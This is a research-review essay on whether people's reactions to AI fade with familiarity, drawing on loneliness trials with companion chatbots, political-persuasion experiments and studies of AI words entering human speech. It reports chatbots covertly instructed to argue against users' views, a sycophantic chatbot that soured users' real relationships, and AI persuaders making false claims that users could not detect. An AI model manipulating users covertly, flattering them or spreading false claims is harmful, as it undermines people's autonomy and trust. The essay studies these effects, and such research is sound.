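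After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much at first feels intrusive, and that people get used to it. That would be a novelty effect that makes people less willing to take advice. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember in the first session, and that group was almost as reluctant as the questionnaire group. The researchers acknowledge that the chatbots' instructions also differed, which is a simpler explanation.

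Willingness to follow advice rose by 0.05 points a session more in the questionnaire group than in the control group. At that rate, four sessions made up 0.20 points of the 0.39-point gap, so about half of it remained on the last day.

### Whether people end up less lonely

Comfort during a conversation might be worth having on its own, but most people who recommend companion chatbots hope they also reduce loneliness in the rest of a person's life. The trials have found little sign of such a reduction over weeks of use.

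In the British trial, people felt 2.5 points better after talking with a warm version than with a cool one, and this advantage also shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups' emotional health differed by 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and their social health, which includes loneliness, by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a benefit from warmth of more than about a tenth of an SD. The trial doesn't show whether a companion is better than none, since both groups talked to AI every weekday. A benefit to very lonely people could also disappear in an average over the general population.

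Another four-week experiment had a similar limitation. Researchers gave 981 people a chatbot and randomised whether they used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but people who were already struggling may have used it more.

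In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games without AI. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But with about 90 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for people's starting scores.

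People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had affected their social lives more. Guingrich and Graziano see this as a possible cause for concern, but their scale counted both help and harm, so a high score might mean that someone's friendships had improved.

The clearest comparison with human contact is a University of British Columbia trial, described in the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). For two weeks, 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop in loneliness at around 9%.

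Freeland Fisher notes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that both kinds of conversation generally made students feel good at the time. A study that asked only about feelings straight after the chat would have missed the difference. After the trial, 33% kept in touch with their human partner and 14% kept chatting with the bot. Part of the human advantage may come from the chance of making a real friend on campus, which better chatbot replies could not provide.

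Larger trials might find small harms. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on an experiment from the research network CESifo that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. The experiment found that talking to a chatbot may make people feel better about the conversation but leave them lonelier. Two groups of 6,000 could reliably detect a difference of 0.05 SD, so with samples this large, the size of an effect matters much more than its statistical significance.

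A chatbot can also change how people feel about the other people in their lives. In the experiment behind *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who used a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral one. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among people who used the flattering chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. The researchers think the narrower gap lowered satisfaction. They also mention that discussing a quarrel with a chatbot that takes the user's side may more directly worsen the user's opinion of the other person.

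Trials with older adults don't settle whether conversational AI reduces loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 people and estimated a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 SD, but the interval runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a 12-week study of 50 older people living alone, which is long for this field. Loneliness fell in the group that followed an enhanced routine with a voice assistant, but both groups used the assistant twice a day, so the study can't show what would have happened without one.

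### A year of surveys

Most of the evidence on periods longer than a few months comes from surveys. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported feeling more emotionally isolated, which was measured with a single question.

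On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly reduce how connected people felt. The evidence of harm therefore comes from one survey question, while the broader measure suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey, only 979 completed all four.

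In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the site more intensively at the start tended to still use it more intensively a year later, and those who kept it up reported lower well-being. The link is weak. Someone one standard deviation above average in initial intensity would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being through continued intensive use.

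Continued heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so the reduced time with others could have come first. For example, someone whose friends have moved away may use a chatbot to fill empty evenings.

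### Feeling heard by a machine

One might expect the AI label to matter most in emotional support, since many people want comfort from someone who can feel. In a crossed experiment reported in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), AI messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, but believing a message came from AI made them feel less heard.

When replies were accurately labelled, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by AI and human replies, according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

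Nautilus describes an experiment in which Perry and colleagues asked 1,000 people to share a recent emotional experience. Half expected a reply from ChatGPT and half from a human, but AI wrote every reply. People reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones when they thought a human had answered. In a second experiment, 40% were willing to wait up to two years for a human response. Few would probably wait that long in practice, but their answers suggest they wanted something besides a well-worded reply.

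The AI label can also help. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 people on support after small upsets, such as a rude remark. Participants who believed their support came from AI worried less that the supporter would think badly of them, and felt better as a result. Participants also found AI more empathetic than they had expected, which made its support seem more effective.

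Familiarity should affect these two advantages differently. The benefit of exceeding low expectations is close to a pure novelty effect, because people who have had fifty kind replies from a chatbot will expect the next one to be kind. The relief of not being judged could last as long as people believe AI doesn't judge them. Raveendhran and Foulk measured outcomes straight after the support and warn that people's expectations may shift with experience, and the effects may shift with them. Labroots (2024) reports that Cheryl Wakslak, who worked on the study of feeling heard, also said the effects it found may change.

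### What the choice of a supporter reveals

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies. In the first, 152 people imagined distressing situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to learn that their father had died, and picked a card from one of two truthfully labeled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". They chose the human deck 57% of the time, yet rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale.

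The quality of the human replies explains much of that gap. Five undergraduate research assistants wrote them, each responding to all 20 situations. In the third study, the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other people whose answers were rated highly. The AI's lead in perceived empathy then fell to 0.18 points, and people chose humans 62% of the time.

People also rated only the replies they had chosen. Comparing each person's ratings of the two sources removes the differences between admirers and critics of AI, but someone may choose AI for a minor annoyance and a human for a bereavement, so the AI's higher ratings don't show that people would have been happier with AI replies every time.

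Still, if people avoid AI support partly because they underestimate it, experience could change their choices. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of participants two weeks of AI replies and then offering everyone the two decks.

### Users who already know

Someone who has talked to a companion app every evening for a year might reasonably object that these experiments don't apply to them. They know their companion is an AI. The experiments on labels show that the same words might comfort them more if they thought a person had written them, but no person is available to talk at two in the morning. For this user, a more relevant comparison is with a journal, a friend who may be asleep, or no reply at all.

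Some people feel supported even when they know they are talking to an AI. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 47-year-old man said he "felt cared for and listened to" by ChatGPT. Others never accept support from an AI. One participant in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying. The average effect of labeling a response as AI covers both kinds of people, but the second kind is unlikely to subscribe to a companion app.

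Regular users' experience with other chatbots also affects how they respond to a new one. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports a one-month study in which people's feelings about their existing AI companion predicted how they saw a generic chatbot not designed for companionship. From the third week, their responses to the two became more similar. Some people may give high ratings to any chatbot, but the growing similarity suggests that they were also starting to treat the new one like their existing companion. A trial that recruits such people will underestimate the novelty effect of a first companion.

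The objection from experience has a weakness, however. People who have used a companion for a year are the ones who didn't give it up. In an invented example, 1,000 people try an app, and it helps 300 of them. A year later, 200 of those 300 still use it, as do 50 of the 700 it didn't help. A survey of current users would show that the app helps 80% of them (200 of 250), although it helped only 30% of the people who tried it.

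Real surveys show at least the first part of this pattern, that people leave selectively. In Zhang and colleagues' follow-up, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using Character.AI, and those who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to have continued. Many of the 743 people who didn't return for the second survey may also have stopped. The researchers adjusted for who came back, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about the missing people that nobody can fully check.

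Users who stay, or who volunteer the most information, aren't always the most contented. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compares Character.AI users who donated their chat histories with users who didn't. The 237 donors had used chatbots for longer and confided in them more, but had lower well-being. A lonely person may keep using a companion that does little for them because they have nobody else to talk to, while someone it helped make friends may delete the app and never see the survey.

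## From a paid first conversation to ordinary use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot and choose the topic for them, whereas people who keep a companion app for a year have chosen to use it. Such experiments can overstate a chatbot's everyday influence even if chatbots are not new to any of the participants.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, so payment isn't the only thing that keeps people talking. But they had already signed up for a survey, and few people start a political debate with a chatbot on their own. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude were about elections or voting, according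 to company figures cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots. If a message changes only the people who receive it, its average effect on a population is the share who receive it multiplied by the average effect on those people. In a survey experiment nearly everyone receives the message, so the experiment mainly measures acceptance.

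To see how many people would choose to receive the message, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. In a survey experiment, the same kind of conversation had raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. If support rose by the same amount among those 73 people, the average effect on everyone who saw the ad would be 0.04 points.

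Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that winning one supporter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video ad. They assumed that the chatbot would work as well outside the survey as in it, but that the ad would keep only 1% of its effect. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. With the median, the ad would cost only about $7 per supporter, so the chatbot's apparent advantage depends on applying a steep discount only to the ad.

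### Eight weeks of covert argument

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla studied both steps in their eight-week field experiment. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined a chatbot platform built for the study. The platform offered web search, voice conversations and a choice between two language models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

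The experiment began with a four-week run-in, during which participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, and the average rating of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. Each week's averages cover only the people who answered that week, so part of the rise may be due to dissatisfied people dropping out.

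In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people who were still active into three groups:

- 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income. It was to do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, in one or two sentences, and at most once per conversation.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people had the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, in the final survey, one conversation with a separate chatbot that argued overtly against their view.

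The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have settled opinions about it and because it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money. Even so, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggestions for conversations about the economy. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered basic income, although the chatbot had raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

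Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069). The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). On a yes-or-no measure of support for a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the overt conversation.

Some participants noticed the covert persuasion. Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the platform 0.12 SD more biased and 0.13 SD more inclined to persuade. They were also 0.11 SD less willing both to keep using it and to recommend it, though they sent about as many messages and trusted it about as much. All participants answered a weekly question about basic income, which may have made the chatbot's remarks easier to spot. People recognised overt persuasion much more easily, rating the openly argumentative chatbot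 1.55 SD more inclined to persuade than a chatbot discussing an unrelated topic.

### Taking the tenfold gap apart

The covert effect was about a tenth of the overt one, partly because many people never heard the chatbot's argument. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who encountered the topic because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its side. If the instruction affected only people who heard the argument, its effect on them was 0.068 SD, about twice the average effect.

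The overt effect was still about five times as large, possibly because most covert arguments were old by the time of the survey, whereas people answered the questions immediately after the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues therefore looked at people who, within 24 hours of the survey, had had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income.

| People in the covert group | Estimated effect (SD) | Overt effect divided by this |
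|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.034 | 10.5 |
| Those who heard the argument | 0.068 | 5.3 |
| Those who heard it, among people with a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 2.6 |

If the last row is right, elapsed time explains about half of the remaining gap. That result is only suggestive, because just 24% of respondents had such a conversation, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and people who discuss money or work with a chatbot that often may be unusual. The first row is also uncertain. If the covert effect were 0.069 SD, the top of its confidence interval, the overt effect would be about five times as large as the covert one, rather than ten times.

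Covert exposure was also weaker. When the chatbot raised basic income, the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. People who saw the covert argument at all saw it in an average of 2.7 conversations, so they may have read roughly 150 words of it in total. That is not much less than in the overt conversation, but they read it in scattered asides while thinking about something else. They also had little opportunity to raise an objection and get an answer.

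People with more natural openings for the argument heard it more often but weren't measurably more persuaded. The one-third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the one-third with the fewest. The extra conversations may still have had an effect, because even if persuasion rose in exact proportion to the number of conversations, the first group would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the second, too little for this experiment to detect.

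An earlier test on the same platform, during the run-in, suggests that getting people to discuss the topic matters a great deal. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to defend social media to some people and give others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one, about five times the covert effect on basic income. The instruction was also more forceful, and the topic was different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

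Some of the overt effect may also come from participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They answered the same questions just before and just after a conversation that was plainly meant to change their minds.

Velez and colleagues also compare their covert effect with 0.45 SD, the average reduction in conspiracy beliefs across nine trials of conversations with AI. That average comes from the AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg (2026). The 0.36 SD from Velez and colleagues' own experiment is the better comparison, because its participants were recruited in the same way and answered the same questions about the same policy.

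### Persuasion after three months of use

The overt conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, even though it came after people had used the platform for about three months. If the novelty of talking to an AI were the main source of AI persuasion, the effect should have been small by then. Distrust doesn't seem to explain why familiar users ignored the covert argument, since they trusted the platform about as much as the control group did.

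This is good evidence that AI persuasion doesn't depend mainly on novelty, but novelty may still explain part of the effect. The overt persuader was a separate chatbot inside the survey, and an openly argumentative chatbot may have felt new to participants even after three months with a helpful assistant. The experiment also didn't include newcomers who had the same conversation in the same week, so it can't show how much familiarity weakened the effect.

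Before the field experiment, the researchers had tested single conversations about basic income on people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Those conversations moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The response in the field experiment was weaker by a third or more, but months of use may not explain the difference, because regular survey takers and voters recruited by email could respond differently for many other reasons.

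The result also covers only a single, unfamiliar policy. All participants had earned money for using the platform, including $4 for each treatment week with at least ten conversations, and they knew the study might show them persuasive material. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. But a company that trained a model to persuade, or let it argue more forcefully, might have a larger effect than the study's restrained instruction did.

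### Why AI out-persuades experts

If novelty isn't the main source of AI's persuasiveness, the content of its messages is the obvious alternative. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss UK policies by text with an AI or a human persuader. Participants didn't know which they were talking to. The researchers offered the most skilled persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and gave the debaters weeks to prepare on issues they had helped choose.

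| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved, in points out of 100 | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

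The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its messages to a human-like length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Before coaching, the debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

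Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. If people can't recognise false claims, experience alone may not make them more resistant.

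The limits on the AI also made it seem more human, by 7.5 points out of 100. People may have been less persuaded because they no longer felt they were talking to an impressive machine. But human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, which the appeal of a machine can't easily explain. The limits also lowered ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much people had learned from it by about 12 points, nearly twice the drop in enjoyment. Testing an AI that gives instant replies with few claims would help separate the effect of the machine's appeal from the effect of its claims.

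The evidence on instructing models to provide information is mixed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, this instruction made models 2.3 points more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried the same instruction on newer models and found no overall benefit. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. So even if the amount of information explains AI's lead over experts, asking a model for more of it doesn't always make the model more persuasive.

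The explanation that content is what persuades people fits the finding that AI labels rarely change how persuasive an argument is. It also helps explain why the covert chatbot had so little effect, since two sentences can't contain dozens of claims.

### How long a changed belief lasts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI then argued against that evidence in a single conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. Such Science's summary, *New study finds that short dialogues with AI chatbots can reduce people's*, quotes the researchers as saying that this effect "did not decay over 2 months time".

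Later studies, mostly on political opinions, found more fading.

| Persuader and topic | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction, social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| The same | 9 weeks | 16% |
| GPT-4o, UK policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Video of a human advocate, immigration | 5 weeks | 56% |
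| Several recent models, UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders, UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

These percentages are rough, and the last one comes from a remaining effect too small to distinguish from zero. Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because the conversation refuted the person's own evidence, whereas people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a policy. No experiment in the table tests that explanation.

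The rows that compare AI with humans are the most useful for judging novelty. In Chen, Kalla and colleagues' immigration experiment, the effects of the chatbot and of a video of a teacher faded at almost the same rate. In the comparison with experts, AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as humans did. If people had changed their views mainly because a new technology excited them, one might expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because that excitement gives them no argument to remember.

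Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that a wish to please researchers does not easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained of the original 12.9, but the other 11 could include answers given to please the researchers, as well as the effects of arguments that people later forgot or rejected.

In the same study, the AI's effect on behaviour did not appear to last. Immediately after the conversation, people who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had talked to professional fundraisers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

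*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced their confidence in their political views for up to 21 days. The experiment found no sign that GPT-4 could increase their confidence when instructed to.

### A lasting effect and a repeated one

Researchers can't infer the effect of the next conversation from how much of the first one's effect remains. In the earlier invented example of a chatbot that argued for a policy once a week, 3 points carried over from the first seven sessions, but the eighth added only 1 point, while a first session added 8.

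Over many conversations, the effect of each later one matters more than the first one's. Suppose someone has a conversation every month, the first moves them by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains by the next one. If later conversations also add 10 points each, the total after each one approaches 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If they add only 2 points each, it approaches 2 / (1 − 0.4), or about 3 points, which is less than the effect of the first conversation.

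A later conversation can also undo an earlier one. In experiments with 2,724 Americans, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that GPT-4o could increase belief in a conspiracy theory and that a corrective conversation then reversed the increase. A person who regularly hears from chatbots on different sides might therefore end up with beliefs close to their original ones.

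There is little evidence on whether repeated persuasion accumulates in ordinary use. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect showed no sign of growing from week to week, but most people had heard too few arguments for much to build up. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the last one to measure how long the covert and overt effects lasted. They cancelled it because the covert effect was small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect survived among people who were already used to the platform.

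## Measuring influence on culture when almost everyone is exposed

Most experiments on AI's influence compare people who encountered AI with people who didn't. This comparison can mismeasure AI's influence on a whole culture, because both groups live in that culture.

In an invented example, people say a certain word 10 times per million words before chatbots arrive. A few years later, chatbot users say it 16 times per million, and people who have never used a chatbot say it 14 times because they picked it up from friends who have. Chatbots raised the rate by 6 among users and by 4 among non-users, but comparing the two groups gives an effect of only 2, because no unaffected group is left to compare users with.

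Experiments on individuals can also overstate an effect. Suppose job applicants who polish their cover letters with AI get interviews 30% of the time instead of 20% when few others do. If every applicant does it and employers hold the same number of interviews, the rate returns to 20%, because employers are now comparing polished letters with each other.

Influence on culture can mean three things. People may pay attention to a work because AI made it, keep using or enjoying AI works, or change what they themselves say and make. These don't always occur together. An AI song can attract headlines without keeping its listeners, and people who dislike AI can still pick up words that chatbots use often.

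### AI music after the headlines

In late 2025, the AI country act Breaking Rust reached No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart with "Walk My Walk". Good Morning America reported more than 3 million Spotify streams in under a month. Xania Monet, an invented R&B singer whose creator sets her own poems to music with the AI tool Suno, became the first AI act to debut on a Billboard radio chart, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

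These successes show that the music drew attention, and later streaming figures give some idea of whether it lasted. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026), a report from the entertainment data company Luminate, counts 117 million US streams for Monet and 71 million for Breaking Rust up to 26 February 2026. But Monet's weekly streams fell from over 7 million in September 2025 to below 3 million by March 2026.

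The fall of more than half could mean that curiosity faded, but songs by people also lose listeners in the months after release. If human newcomers with similar early success had similar declines, novelty would not be needed to explain Monet's. The remaining streams are also hard to interpret. Some may come from automatic recommendations, and some listeners may not know the songs are AI-generated, because many platforms don't label them.

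The Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify while posing as a human rock band, according to UPM (2025), a blog at Madrid's technical university. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) reports that its songs had appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist. Listeners who believed the band was human can't have been listening out of curiosity about AI. But a monthly listener may have played one song once, and Schomer counts only 4.4 million US streams for the band's catalogue.

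The number of AI songs uploaded is a poor guide to how much people listen to them. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), AI tracks made up about 44% of daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer but less than 3% of streams, and Deezer judged most of those streams fraudulent. If its detection tool is accurate, genuine listening to AI songs accounted for less than 1.5% of all streams.

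Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026) calls AI music "no longer a novelty at the margins". Its example is a Breaking Rust song with 58.7% of its activity in the US, but that share measures only where the listeners are, not how many there are or whether they come back. Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* (2026) reports an estimate of 595 million Spotify streams for the ten most popular AI acts. That total is cumulative, so it wouldn't fall even if everyone stopped listening.

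Repeat listening by the same people would be better evidence that their interest goes beyond curiosity. A streaming service could count how many of the people who first played an AI act in the week it made headlines deliberately played it again three months later. It could then do the same for a human newcomer in the same genre who had also been in the news. If the AI act kept as large a share of its listeners, its appeal would probably not depend on novelty. The service would also need to ask listeners whether they knew the act was AI to find out whether they had accepted AI music.

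Surveys suggest that acceptance of AI-made music was falling. Schomer reports that more Americans would be less interested in a song if they knew it was AI-made than would be more interested. The gap was 13 percentage points in May 2025 and 20 that November. Each survey had about 1,700 respondents, so if a third of them were indifferent, the 7-point change has a margin of error of roughly 5 points. Among the youngest listeners, the gap widened by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the data don't establish that young people's interest fell fastest.

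If people were simply getting used to AI music, their hostility should have shrunk. But two surveys six months apart can't show a long-term trend, and neither included a question about people's reasons. Schomer suggests that campaigns by musicians and worries about jobs contributed to the hostility.

### Chatbots' favourite words in human speech

The best evidence that AI changes what people themselves produce comes from vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" far more than people did. Unscripted conversation is better evidence of influence than writing, because speakers choose their own words, while a writer can paste "delve" from a chatbot without adopting it.

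Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous speech. The latest version of the study covers episodes up to April 2026. The researchers had no group of English speakers unexposed to ChatGPT, so they compared words instead of people.

Their method, called synthetic control, has three steps:

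1. Find words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.
2. Combine them in a weighted mix whose popularity followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.
3. Use the mix to estimate how common "delve" would have been afterwards without ChatGPT.

In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after the release was 44% above the estimate from the mix (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). For example, if the mix implied that 100 of every 10,000 episodes would contain the word, 144 did. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a sample across all categories, while sports podcasts had a slight decline.

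Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date and found no comparable change, which makes it unlikely that the increase merely continued an existing trend.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two randomly chosen synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's word choices without their realising it, though it tested this only after a short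 delay.

### Comparing words with synonyms and earlier trends

Words can also become more common because people are discussing different subjects. Comparing a word with its synonyms helps rule this out. If "delve" rose because podcasters were talking more about investigating things, "explore" and "examine" should have risen too.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, made this comparison with 22 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts. The average use of 20 words associated with AI rose by about 23%, while that of their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could have been chance. Among the AI-associated words, use of "surpass" more than doubled, but use of "crucial" fell by about a quarter.

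Synonyms are an imperfect comparison for a word that is becoming popular, because that word may replace them. Suppose people say "explore" 90 times and "delve" 10 times, and then replace 5 uses of "explore" with "delve". "Delve" rises by 50% and "explore" falls by about 6%, so the gap between these changes slightly exaggerates the rise in "delve". Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding close synonyms from their mixes of comparison words.

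*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) compared news articles from 2020–2021 with those from 2023–2024. In each language, it tracked the 20 words that an OpenAI model overused most when completing human-written sentences. Use of these words rose by an average of 15.1%, while use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. In ten languages with records back to 2012, earlier shifts were smaller. But journalists may have used AI to write some of the articles, so these results don't show how much their own vocabulary changed.

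### How avoidance hides influence

The rise of "delve" did not last. Over the last six months of the podcast data, its use was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the sample across all categories.

Academic writing had already shown a similar reversal. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, studied the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm" as signs of ChatGPT use. Use of these words began to fall almost immediately. Use of "significant", a much more common word that ChatGPT also favours, kept rising, presumably because it doesn't make readers suspicious.

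OpenAI's newer models also use "delve" less, which could also explain the decline. Geng and Trotta argue that the drop came too early for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to have caused it. They attribute it to authors deleting the suspicious words or telling the chatbot to avoid them. In a small experiment in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), participants also became wary when "delve" appeared in an abstract's first sentence.

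The use of "delve" rose and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. If a novelty effect had merely worn off, its use should have returned to that level. People had apparently learned to associate the word with AI and begun to avoid it, which is another way AI influenced their speech. At some point during the decline, "delve" must have been about as common as it would have been without ChatGPT. A study that looked only at that moment would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT had no effect on the word.

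Researchers should therefore track inconspicuous words as well as famous ones. In podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common after "delve" declined. Researchers should also measure speech and writing separately. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that "underscore" was the most frequent AI-associated word in the full texts of papers, but Yakura and colleagues found that it became less common in podcasts. Some words that AI adds to papers may never enter their authors' speech.

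### Whether writing becomes more alike

AI can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more similar. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which some writers of very short stories could get ideas from AI. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative on average, but the stories were more like one another. An experiment that measured only the quality of each story would have missed this loss of diversity, which can be seen only by comparing stories.

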